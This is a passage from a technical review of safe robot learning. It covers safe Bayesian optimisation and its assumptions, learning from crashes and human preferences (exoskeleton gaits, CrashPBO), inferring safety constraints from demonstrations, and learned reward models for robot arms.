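| Width | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
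|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With the fixed width, 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function (about 29%) included an unsafe trial, but the average over all functions was 4%. This helps explain why published trials with a width of 2 often go well. However, an engineer can't tell beforehand whether the machine will behave like an average function or the worst one.

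The correct formula prevented every violation, but in 30% of runs the algorithm never started. Doubling the assumed norm raised this share to 68%. So if an engineer chooses a very large norm to be safe, the robot may learn nothing.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the norm of a real performance function. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for it and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Calculations from a finite number of function values generally give lower bounds, which are useless for safety. Fiedler and colleagues also object to finding a suitable width by trial and error, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

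Safety also depends on the model's other settings, such as the length scale. Stenger and colleagues report that wrong model settings caused safety violations when Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) tuned an autonomous race car. Re-estimating these settings as data come in is known to produce poor estimates in Bayesian optimisation, because the algorithm chooses its own data. The quadrotor studies therefore fixed the settings in advance, with a short length scale of 0.05 for both gains.

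Data from similar machines may provide better values. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2023) use data from earlier tasks to choose the model, and check how reliable its uncertainty estimates are before using it. On a high-precision motion system, this made tuning faster while keeping it safe. The approach is promising for a manufacturer with many similar machines, but less so for the first robot of its kind.

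### A limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO that doesn't use the Gaussian process to judge safety. It needs only a limit L on how steeply the function can change and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring y at one setting, it adds every setting at distance d that satisfies

y − E − L·d ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. This is SafeOpt's expansion rule with y − E in place of the lower end of the confidence interval. Suppose the threshold is 0, the measurement is 1, the noise is at most 0.1 and the slope is at most 2. The true value at the tested setting is then at least 0.9, so every setting within 0.9/2 = 0.45 is safe.

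If both limits are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which of the safe settings to try next, so a wrong length scale can slow the search but can't make it unsafe, and the engineer can adjust the confidence width freely. In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs, and reached 90.9% of the available performance. It did better than SafeOpt with the correct norm on both counts.

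A noisy measurement can fall below the threshold even when the setting is safe, so the operator may stop the machine unnecessarily. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the noise allowance to avoid these false alarms.

There is no proof that LoSBO will find the best safely reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some unusual cases. More seriously, the engineer must know the slope limit. In the tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the test function and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown function. Estimating the limit from trials on the robot doesn't solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe.

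If the true slope in the example were 4 instead of 2, the value at a distance of 0.45 could be as low as −0.9. But a very cautious slope limit slows progress. Controllers can go from stable to unstable over a small change in gain, and L has to be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the range. With L = 20, each measurement in the example would certify settings only up to 0.045 away.

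A slope is still easier to reason about than a norm because it describes how sensitive the machine is to changes in its settings. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving the slope limit from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the method to several safety functions, each with its own limit. This matters in practice, since the quadrotor needed separate limits on tracking error and rotation. Stenger and colleagues agree that finding a valid slope limit isn't trivial.

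### Noise with rare large errors

Most of the proofs also assume that large measurement errors are very rare and that the noise level is the same for every setting. Real sensors can violate both assumptions. For example, lidar and radar sometimes produce large errors, and a robot's readings may be much noisier when its gains are high.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces these assumptions with simulated noise. Before each trial, a computer draws many random errors from a model of the sensor and uses the largest as the noise limit. The confidence band is then wide enough for errors up to those limits. For one measured function and the accuracy levels in the paper's tests, the method requires 71 draws at the first trial and 171 at the 200th.

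In an artificial example, the noise had occasional large errors and grew with the setting. The new method stayed safe, while a standard method tried unsafe settings. However, the standard method was configured for a noise level of 0.00001, and at a setting of 0.5 the scale of the actual noise was 0.1, which is 10,000 times as large. This weakens the comparison, because part of the difference may come from that choice rather than from the shape of the noise.

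Tokmak and colleagues also tuned two controller parameters for a simulated Franka robot arm. The reward increased over 200 trials with no violations. The test used normally distributed noise, so it doesn't show how the method handles rare large errors on a robot. With the values they chose, the theorem allows about a 10% chance of a violation.

The method solves only the noise problem. An engineer still needs a noise model to sample from, and if it leaves out the sensor's worst errors, the limits will be too low. The proof also assumes a known norm, which all the experiments set to 1, so the objection by Fiedler and colleagues still applies.

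### When a crash leaves no measurement

A small legged robot that falls during a jump may only need somebody to pick it up. For robots like this, a few crashes may be acceptable if allowing them speeds up learning, and tuning doesn't need a safe initial setting.

Crashes make tuning difficult because they can leave the learning algorithm without measurements. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) studies a four-legged robot that learns to jump. A successful jump provides measurements of height and electric current, but after a failed jump the only data is that the controller setting failed.

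If the algorithm leaves out failed trials, the Gaussian process has no data in the region where the robot crashes. Its predictions there remain uncertain, so a method that favors uncertain settings may keep returning to that region.

The simplest way to handle a crash is to record a fixed low reward for it, but somebody has to choose the number. Suppose successful rewards are around 0 and an untried setting is one length scale away from a crash. With the common squared-exponential kernel and no other data nearby, a penalty of −1 lowers the predicted reward there to about −0.6, and a penalty of −10 lowers it to about −6. The larger penalty may make the algorithm avoid a good setting close to the crash boundary, while the smaller one may not prevent further crashes. A sudden drop in reward is also hard for a Gaussian process to fit, because the model assumes a smooth function.

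Another option is to use whatever the robot measured before it failed. For a walking robot, the distance covered before a fall is a natural reward, since an early fall automatically scores less. This doesn't work for a jump, where there may be nothing useful to measure until the robot lands.

Stenger and colleagues describe a method that uses virtual data points. After each crash, the algorithm records a pessimistic prediction from its model in place of a measurement. If the model predicted a reward of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the algorithm might record the value two standard deviations lower, which is 1. This penalty adapts to the scale of the rewards and usually fits the surrounding data better than an arbitrary number. The method is also easy to combine with other forms of Bayesian optimisation. But the recorded value is still a guess, and it contains no information about how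 close the robot was to succeeding.

A separate model can estimate the probability of success from the record of successes and crashes. This avoids inventing a reward, but a yes-or-no record doesn't distinguish a jump that barely succeeded from one that succeeded easily.

Marco and colleagues use one Gaussian process to learn from both successful trials and crashes. It models a quantity that explains why the robot fails, such as the current during a jump. A successful trial gives a measured value below some threshold c, while a crash shows only that the value was above c. The algorithm also estimates c from the data, so nobody needs to know it in advance.

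The algorithm then chooses the next setting by multiplying two numbers:

expected improvement in reward × probability of success

Suppose one setting has an expected improvement of 4 centimetres and a 90% chance of success, and another has 10 centimetres and 30%. Multiplying the two numbers gives scores of 3.6 and 3.0, so the robot tries the first setting. If the second setting's expected improvement were 15 centimetres, its score would be 4.5 and the robot would try it, despite a 70% chance of a crash. Only the setting recommended at the end has to succeed with high probability.

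On the real robot, this method found significantly higher jumps than manual tuning and gave a useful estimate of the threshold. This shows that a robot can learn from crashes without a hand-picked penalty. However, the method trades the risk of a crash against reward during learning, so it isn't suitable where a crash could hurt somebody.

A failure budget limits the number of failures the robot may have during the whole tuning process. Stenger and colleagues place this approach between safe exploration, which tries to avoid every violation, and methods that restrict only the final setting. They cite an application to a climbing legged robot.

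A failure budget limits the number of actual failures, whereas the risk limits discussed earlier apply to the probability of failure. Suppose an engineer has parts for three repairs and each risky trial has a 20% chance of a crash. Ten independent risky trials would cause two crashes on average, with a 12% chance of more than three. An algorithm with a budget of three would have to stop taking risks after the third crash, so it should take its early risks where a failure would provide the most information. A budget counts all failures equally, so it makes sense only if the engineer can accept the worst possible crash each time.

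## Experiments in which a person supplies the reward

A sensor can measure how high a robot jumps, but not whether an assisted walk feels comfortable. When the reward depends only on a person's judgement, the robot has to estimate it from what that person reports or demonstrates. People give inconsistent scores when asked to rate each trial, but they are more reliable at saying which of two trials they preferred.

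### From comparisons to a reward

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used comparisons to adjust an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves its wearer's legs. They assume that every setting x has a hidden reward f(x), and that the wearer perceives it with a random error of standard deviation σ. The wearer prefers whichever trial seems better, so

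P(wearer prefers A to B) = Φ( [f(A) − f(B)] / (√2 · σ) )

In this model, called the probit model, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The factor √2 appears because the wearer judges two trials, each with its own error. If σ is 1 and A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the wearer prefers A with probability Φ(0.71) = 0.76. If A's reward is 3 higher, the probability is 0.98.

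The algorithm estimates the reward from the wearer's answers. Suppose the rewards of two settings, A and B, differ by 1, and each setting is initially equally likely to be the better one. If the wearer prefers A once, the probability that A is better rises to 76%. If the wearer prefers A again when the comparison is repeated, it rises to 91%. A Gaussian process extends this calculation to all settings at once, so one comparison also provides information about similar, untried settings.

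Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, replaced Φ with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives surprising answers a higher probability. If both formulas give the wearer a 76% chance of picking the better setting at a difference of 1, then at a difference of 4 the chance of picking the worse one is 0.2% under the probit model and 1% under the logistic one. A careless answer therefore distorts the estimate less, and learning improved in their tests.

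Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every setting would leave all the predicted answers unchanged, so the algorithm can't tell whether the preferred setting is good or just less bad than the other. This is a problem for safety, because a person can prefer one dangerous trial to another. In most of the later studies, the person therefore also reports whether a trial was acceptable.

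### What demonstrations leave open

A person can also show the robot what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Many functions fit, including one that gives zero reward everywhere. The demonstrations also don't show whether the person is following a preference or a rule. If a driver goes the long way round a park, the driver may like the view, or the road through the park may be closed to cars. If the road is closed but the robot infers only a mild dislike of it, the robot will drive through the park when saving time matters enough.

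Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that the inferred reward can be unsafe even if the demonstrator behaves perfectly. When some risk is allowed, the best policy may mix a risky route with a safe one. A reward function that makes this mixture optimal must value both routes equally, so taking the risky route every time is also optimal, even though it exceeds the risk limit. Crash penalties fail in this setting for the same reason.

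Lindner and colleagues therefore infer the safety limits and leave the demonstrators' rewards unknown. Their method, CoCoRL, uses demonstrations from people who all obey the same limits but pursue different aims, such as drivers with different destinations and tastes. It describes each demonstrator's behaviour by the expected discounted totals of certain features, and assumes every safety cost is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. If two policies are within the limits, any mixture of them is too.

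Suppose the features are time spent close to other cars and time spent at high speed. One safe driver has totals of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. A policy with totals of 4 and 4 must be safe, because it is halfway between two safe ones. CoCoRL excludes a policy with 6 and 6, which might be unsafe. It also excludes a policy with 1 and 1, because it doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer, and driving too slowly may break a rule too. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set of policies larger than CoCoRL's is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

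The robot can then maximize a new reward within this set. Its behavior will be safe as long as the demonstrations are safe, even if they are poor in every other respect. To approach the best safe policy, the robot needs varied demonstrations that are close to optimal for the demonstrators' own aims.

The proof can require a lot of data because the feature totals are averages over many runs. With ten features, five limits, 200 demonstrators, γ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 49,500 runs from each demonstrator to keep any excess below 0.1, when the largest possible total is 10. Allowing an excess of 1 reduces this to about 500 runs each.

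Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on random grids and on a simulated road junction. On the grids, it always returned safe policies, while none of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did. At the junction, it learned from cars turning left or right, then drove straight on safely, even when the other drivers became more aggressive. The inverse reinforcement learning methods usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and failed to keep safe distances when these constraints conflicted with the reward.

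CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. With fewer, the policy search sometimes found no policy in the safe set, and the car stopped before the junction and stayed there. All the demonstrations came from a computer, so the tests don't show how the method performs when it learns from human drivers who occasionally break the rules.

An earlier approach learns more from each demonstration but requires knowing the demonstrator's objective. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) searches for routes that would have met that objective better than the route taken, and infers that they must be forbidden, since otherwise the demonstrator would have used one. This inference fails if the objective is unknown, because the demonstrator may simply have disliked the alternative. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023)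 infers limits that several tasks share, and gives conditions under which they keep a robot safe on a new task. Its theory doesn't cover errors from having a limited number of demonstrations.

### Finding a comfortable walk

Both exoskeleton studies by Tucker and colleagues used Atalante, a device with 12 motorised joints for people who can't move their legs. Researchers often assess walking aids by energy use, but that is a poor measure of comfort here because the wearer doesn't have to make an effort to walk. The gaits came from a library that engineers had computed in advance to be stable, so the wearer's answers could change which gait the device used but couldn't create an unstable one.

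In the first study, three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each trial, they compared the gait only with the previous one, because they had difficulty remembering more than two. They could also suggest a longer or shorter step, which Tucker and colleagues recorded as a preference for the suggested gait. Afterwards, each person walked with the gaits that the model rated best, average and worst, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All three people's rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance about once in 216 attempts.

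This method updates its estimate for every possible gait after each trial, so, like the original SafeOpt, it becomes impractical with many parameters. In the second study, the algorithm therefore considered only the gaits the wearer had already judged and those along a random line through the best gait found so far. It drew a new line for each trial.

Six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton tried 30 gaits each, which took about an hour. Each then compared their predicted best gait with four random ones. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. The total of 20 out of 24 is a good result for so few trials, although a random gait is easy to beat. A measure of static balance fitted one person's preferences but did worse for the other five, and Tucker and colleagues conclude that probably no single formula captures everyone's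 idea of comfort.

A search for the best gait can expose the wearer to many unpleasant ones on the way. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, therefore asked wearers to label each gait as "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". "Very bad" meant that the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat it. The labels give the reward scale a fixed point, b, below which a gait is very bad. The algorithm tries a gait only if

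predicted reward + λ · standard deviation > b

The exoskeleton trials used λ = 0.45, which is optimistic. Suppose b is 0 and a gait has a predicted reward of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 1. Adding 0.45 standard deviations to the prediction gives 0.15, which is above b, so the algorithm may try the gait even though its model gives a 62% chance that the gait is very bad. The rule permits gaits with up to a 67% chance of being very bad. SafeOpt would instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. Li and colleagues accept occasional bad gaits because they consider the stricter methods too cautious for this purpose. In simulation, setting λ to −0.45 led to fewer very bad trials, and the algorithm predicted preferences about as well as a search with no restriction.

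Three non-disabled people each tried 30 of 1,750 possible gaits and then ten more to check the model's predictions. Most predicted labels were within one category of the wearer's label. This is a weak test, because a prediction of "neutral" is within one category of "bad", "neutral" and "good". Li and colleagues also left out gaits that the model predicted to be very bad, which spared the wearers discomfort but means the check doesn't show how many of those gaits would have been acceptable.

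None of the people in these three studies had paralysed legs. Both research groups note that they still need to test people with paraplegia, whose preferences may well differ.

### Letting a person adjust the safety filter

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, combined preferences with a safety filter on a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. The robot had to walk between obstacles that it located by camera. The filter changes the walking command as little as possible while keeping

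rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

Here h is the robot's margin from an obstacle, which depends on distance and heading. If h is 0.2 metres and α is 0.5, the margin may shrink by at most 0.1 metres per second. With α = 5, it may shrink by up to 1 metre per second. The robot's top speed was 0.3 metres per second, so the filter would not slow the robot down until it was much closer to the obstacle. Three more numbers add protection against errors in the robot's movement and its camera measurements.

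With large enough values for these three numbers, the filter provably limits how far the robot can stray beyond the safe region. But when Cosner and colleagues used worst-case estimates, the robot was safe but failed to make progress towards its goal. They therefore let a person tune all four numbers by comparing trials and labelling each one safe or unsafe. The algorithm avoided settings that had more than about a 31% chance of being unsafe according to its model.

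Tuning began with 30 rounds of three trials in simulation, where the obstacle positions were deliberately wrong by 10 centimetres. Seven rounds in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass followed, also with three trials each. The simulated trials produced only minor safety violations, and with the final settings the robot passed between the obstacles in both real environments. Cosner and colleagues refer only to "the user", so the result may reflect one person's taste.

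The user's preferred value of α rose from 3 in simulation to 4 indoors and 5 outdoors. Because 5 was the highest value in the search, the user might have chosen an even bolder filter. One of the parameters that protect against camera errors had a worst-case estimate of 0.485, but the search allowed at most 0.05, and the user preferred zero indoors. The proof with those estimates therefore covers none of the settings the robot tried.

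Here the person's judgement of performance also changes the safety margins, whereas with a shield the reward does not affect which actions are allowed. Cosner and colleagues consider this acceptable because in their task a setting labelled unsafe is undesirable but not catastrophic. For a robot that carries hot liquid past people, the user could mistake a run of luck for a good setting.

### Reporting a crash

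*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) introduces CrashPBO, a method that lets users report crashes, such as a drone falling out of the air, in addition to preferences between trials. Any outcome that the user strongly rejects counts as a crash, provided that the robot can recover. Users don't have to choose a numerical penalty for crashes. Choosing one was among the difficulties of handling crashes as missing data in ordinary tuning.

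CrashPBO turns each report into extra comparisons:

- If a trial crashes, the algorithm records that it was worse than every successful trial so far.
- If a trial succeeds, the algorithm records that it was better than every crashed trial so far.
- If both trials in a pair succeed, the algorithm also records which one the user preferred.

Suppose there have been eight successes and three crashes. Another crash would add eight comparisons, one with each success. Another success would instead add three, one with each crash, plus the user's preference if the other trial in the pair also succeeded. The algorithm never compares two crashes, so at least one of the first two trials must succeed for there to be anything to compare.

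The extra comparisons lower the estimated reward around the crashed setting. Without them, a crash counts as a single lost comparison, and the search may soon return to the same region. The algorithm chooses the next pair by the expected reward of the better of the two trials, which favours uncertain settings. Suppose the best setting so far has a reward of 2. Pairing it with a new setting that has a predicted reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 gives an expected best reward of 2.40. A new setting with a predicted reward of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives only 2.12, so the algorithm tries the riskier setting.

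One weakness is that the model treats the extra comparisons as independent evidence, although they all come from one event. If a gust of wind causes a crash after eight successes, the setting loses eight comparisons at once. Chance does affect results on real machines. In the pendulum trials described below, the same initial setting failed in one run and succeeded in another.

### Fewer crashes in simulation

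Menn and colleagues compared CrashPBO with the same method without crash reports. They used four standard test functions and random functions with one to eight parameters, and chose the crash threshold so that about half of all settings failed. They also varied whether the user compares each new trial with the best so far, each new trial with the previous one, or two new trials with each other.

| Comparison | Crashes per trial, standard | Crashes per trial, CrashPBO | Final performance, standard | Final performance, CrashPBO |
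|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the best so far | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| With the last trial | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Two new trials | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Reporting crashes reduced them by 63% when the user compared each trial with the best so far, but only by a third when the user compared two new trials. Much of the 63% reduction is due to the standard method crashing far more often in the first mode. An engineer who already compares two new trials would reduce crashes from 0.18 to 0.11 (39%) by switching to CrashPBO and comparing each trial with the best. Performance rose slightly in all three modes, but by much less than it varied between tests.

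The same tests included SafeOpt, which received numerical measurements instead of comparisons. When its model settings were correct, SafeOpt had few crashes but performed no better than random search, because it explored so little. On the standard test functions, where Menn and colleagues had to choose the settings by rule of thumb, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO and sometimes never left its initial safe region. This agrees with Fiedler and colleagues' finding that SafeOpt's safety depends on model settings that nobody knows in practice. However, CrashPBO has no safety guarantee, and it learns where crashes happen from crashes during its own trials.

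### A drone, a pendulum and a wheeled robot

In the first hardware trial, three members of the laboratory each tuned two timing parameters for a small quadcopter's backflip. They started from the same setting and made 15 flights each. One ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. An engineer would have had to write three different reward functions to get these results. Each person crashed two or three times, a failure rate of 13% to 20%.

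The second experiment used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to swing a hanging rod upright. The user tuned three parameters in 20 trials with each method, first without and then with an added 5-gram weight.

| Failed swing-ups in 20 trials | CrashPBO | Standard method | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weight | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| With weight | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Across both versions, CrashPBO failed in 10 of 40 trials and the standard method in 16. Chance could easily produce this difference, especially with only one run per method and version. In the version without the weight, the user also reported four successful swing-ups as crashes because the movement was too aggressive and could wear out the machine. Twenty trials took about 15 minutes with a person giving feedback and five with random search.

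The third robot, the Mini Wheelbot, balances on a single wheel while a person steers it with a joystick. The user tuned four parameters in 20 trials for each of two tasks, driving a figure of eight around cones and crossing a ramp. The user reported four crashes in the first task because the motion was unstable, and three in the second because the robot turned too slowly. Slow turning isn't dangerous, so the reported crashes reflect dissatisfaction as well as danger.

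These trials show that the method works on quite different machines without changes to the algorithm's settings. They provide little evidence of how well it would work for other people. Menn and colleagues report that their users gave consistent feedback, and they leave the effect of inconsistent feedback to future work.

### What a crash costs in time

A crashed quadcopter flight took a median of 75 seconds, including the reset, and a successful one took 25. If a share p of the flights crash, the time per trial is roughly

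75p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 50p seconds

With the simulated crash rates of 0.30 and 0.11, this gives 40 and 30.5 seconds, a saving of 24%. With the mean times of 77 and 34 seconds, the saving is 17%. These savings are only illustrative, because they combine crash rates from simulated functions with times from real flights. Nobody flew the quadcopter with the standard method, so that method's real crash rate is unknown.

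The saving in the first calculation is less than two and a half minutes over 15 flights. Crash reports become much more valuable if crashes cause damage. If one crash in ten breaks a part that takes an hour to replace, each crash adds another 360 seconds on average. The time per trial then rises to 148 seconds at the higher crash rate and 70 seconds at the lower one.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

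CrashPBO learns from failures that have already happened, and so does the algorithm in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), which is for robots with a known reward but an unknown safety cost. An evaluator labels recorded segments of behaviour, marking a segment unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. The algorithm treats a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. With enough consistent labels, it can mistake a harmless state for a dangerous one but not the reverse. However, the robot has to behave unsafely before the evaluator can label that behaviour.

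In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) ask people to judge behaviour that hasn't happened. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a simulator from recorded movements and uses it to generate imagined runs. A person labels each step of these runs as good, neutral or unsafe, and a set of neural networks learns to predict the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions, and the robot acts on the learned reward only after that.

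ReQueST generates four kinds of imagined run. Some have the highest predicted reward, which exposes mistakes that the robot would otherwise exploit. Others have the lowest predicted reward, so that the person sees plenty of unsafe behaviour. The remaining two kinds are runs on which the networks disagree and runs that differ most from earlier ones.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, the robot trained in the lower left corner of a map, near its goal, and then had to reach the same goal from the upper right, near a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the robot never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on places the robot had visited never learned about the trap, and their robots failed in 75% of runs. The task strongly favours ReQueST, because robots using the other methods had almost no chance of encountering the trap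 during training.

This result also leaves out the risk of training the simulator, which learned from random movements that can themselves be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues point out that one simulator can serve many tasks, so this data need not be collected again for each one, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random movements.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used feedback from real people to train a simulated robot to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first spent 160 hours steering the robot safely, which produced about 15,000 recordings for training a learned simulator. One contractor then spent eight hours watching clips generated by that simulator and drawing a curve for each to show how good every moment was. Another two hours went into clips that the current reward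 model rated especially high or low.

Training caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These falls were all mistakes the contractors made while recording the data, so more careful steering could have brought the number close to zero. Even in its best case, the standard algorithm fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Its penalty for each fall was 1, and it failed to learn the task when Rahtz and colleagues raised the penalty to 5 or 10.

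The safer robot collected two apples on average, while the standard one collected all three. People supplied only part of the reward. The contractors' curves rewarded the robot for being close to an apple, which would have taught it to stand beside one, so Rahtz and colleagues programmed a bonus for eating the apple.

In a second task, the distance between two blocks determined the reward signal, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard algorithm learned to push the blocks apart for a permanently high reward and largely ignored the apples. The ReQueST robot, which learned its reward from people's curves, was the only one that could do the task, but it still touched the blocks fairly often when they were close to its path.

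The simulator took 94% of the human working time. The reward model stopped improving after about 250 curves, while the simulator kept getting more accurate with more data. A learned simulator also has to be accurate about dangers that are rare or absent in its data. In the platform task, removing all recordings with falls made little difference to safety, because people could still recognise the edge and mark it as dangerous.

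The boundary between safe and unsafe states is not always so easy to see. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, a safe state that becomes unsafe as soon as the gripper opens. One could train the simulator on recordings of plastic cups falling and hope that it generalises to porcelain. Rahtz and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot.

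## Robot arms that learn their reward from camera images

A robot arm learning to plug in a cable may need hundreds of attempts. Scoring them all by hand takes a lot of time, and often no formula can score them because no sensor on the arm measures whether the plug is fully in. Many laboratories therefore train a neural network to recognise success in camera images and use its output as the reward. This makes learning on a physical arm practical, but any mistake the network makes becomes a mistake in the reward.

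### The practice loop

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a system that later work often builds on. Training has five steps:

1. A person steers the arm through the task with a 3D mouse and presses a button when the task is complete. This gives about 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else, and takes about five minutes.
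2. A neural network learns to tell the two kinds of image apart. It becomes the detector, which gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If it makes mistakes, the team can record more examples of those situations and retrain it.
3. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task.
4. The arm practises, and a neural-network relative of Q-learning keeps updating the policy. Half the data for each update come from demonstrations and half from practice.
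5. When the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person takes over with the mouse. The system adds these corrections to both sets of data.

The tasks included inserting a memory card, using two arms to fit a car dashboard, and flipping an object in a pan. On most tasks, the detector was right on 95% to 99% of its test images. The exception was knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, where a person scored each attempt instead.

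Most policies trained for 1 to 2.5 hours, and the one for fitting a timing belt took six hours. Afterwards, the arm succeeded in every test trial, and nearly every task had 100 trials. At 95% confidence, 100 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Policies that only imitated people succeeded in about half of their trials on average.

The corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the arm flipped the object in every trial, but it succeeded in 48% of trials with the memory card and none with the dashboard. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at all three tasks.

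### Replacing the person's corrections

HIL-SERL needs somebody to watch the arm throughout training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace this person's corrections with geometric rules based on a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, has three rules:

- At each step, the system compares the arm's position with a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward over time. If the nearest point in this section is more than 2 centimetres away and lies ahead, the system guides the arm to within 5 millimetres of it.
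- If the arm is near the object and makes less than 5 millimetres of progress along the path in 20 steps, the system moves it to a preset recovery point. It then replays the demonstrated movement from there up to contact.
- When the arm completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches off the first two rules.

The table compares the training time each system needed to reach 50 successes in 50 trials. The last column shows how well a version without corrections, which started with 20 demonstrations, performed after training for as long as AutoSERL.

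| Task | AutoSERL (min) | HIL-SERL (min) | Successes without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert USB connector | 8 | 6 | 20/50 |
| Insert plug | 8 | 8 | 0/50 |
| Hang up a hanger | 33 | 48 | 0/50 |
| Hang up correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6/50 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0/50 |
| Open a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0/50 |

These results show that simple rules can replace a person's corrections on short tasks with one target object. Fixed starting positions made the tasks easier, but in a separate test with the plug, AutoSERL also handled starting positions that varied by up to 3 centimetres. People still labelled each success, so the work doesn't show that one demonstration can also replace the reward signal.

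When Liu and colleagues removed the recovery rule but kept the path rule, the arm learned more slowly than it did with no rules, because the path rule could guide it into positions where it got stuck.

Other systems still rely on a person but need less help over time. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the share of steps under human control fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses takeovers to teach the policy which situations to avoid. On a task with a cube, this raised the number of successes in 30 trials from 25 to 30. *UniIntervene++* (2026) automatically decides when to intervene and when to return control, but keeps a human override as a separate safety layer.

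### One reward model for many tasks

A HIL-SERL detector works for only one task. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on both images and text, can evaluate a video against a written instruction such as "pull the drawer out". In principle, one model can supply the reward for many tasks.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 robot videos, which the models had to score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini from 2025, was off by 0.69 points on average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. A smaller model that Lee and colleagues trained for this task did slightly better than GPT-5 mini, at 0.67.

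In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on over a million videos, including many failures. The model learns to estimate progress on a task and to judge which of two videos shows the task done better, much as the exoskeleton wearers compared two walks. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an earlier model, VLAC. *Event2Reward* (2026) presents a later one that needs about a minute of human labelling per task. All four groups used their models to train physical arms.

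| Reward model | Task | Practice | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC | Four tasks | 200 episodes | about 30% | about 90% |
| RoboReward | Move a toy onto a towel | 6,000 steps | 5% | 50% |
| RoboReward | Open a drawer | 6,000 steps | 10% | 80% |
| Robometer | One-stage task | up to 45 minutes | 20% | 85% |
| Robometer | Two-stage task | 10,000 steps | 20% | 70% |
| Event2Reward | Three insertion tasks | 30 minutes | not given here | 60% |
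| Event2Reward | Three other tasks | 30 minutes | not given here | 90% |

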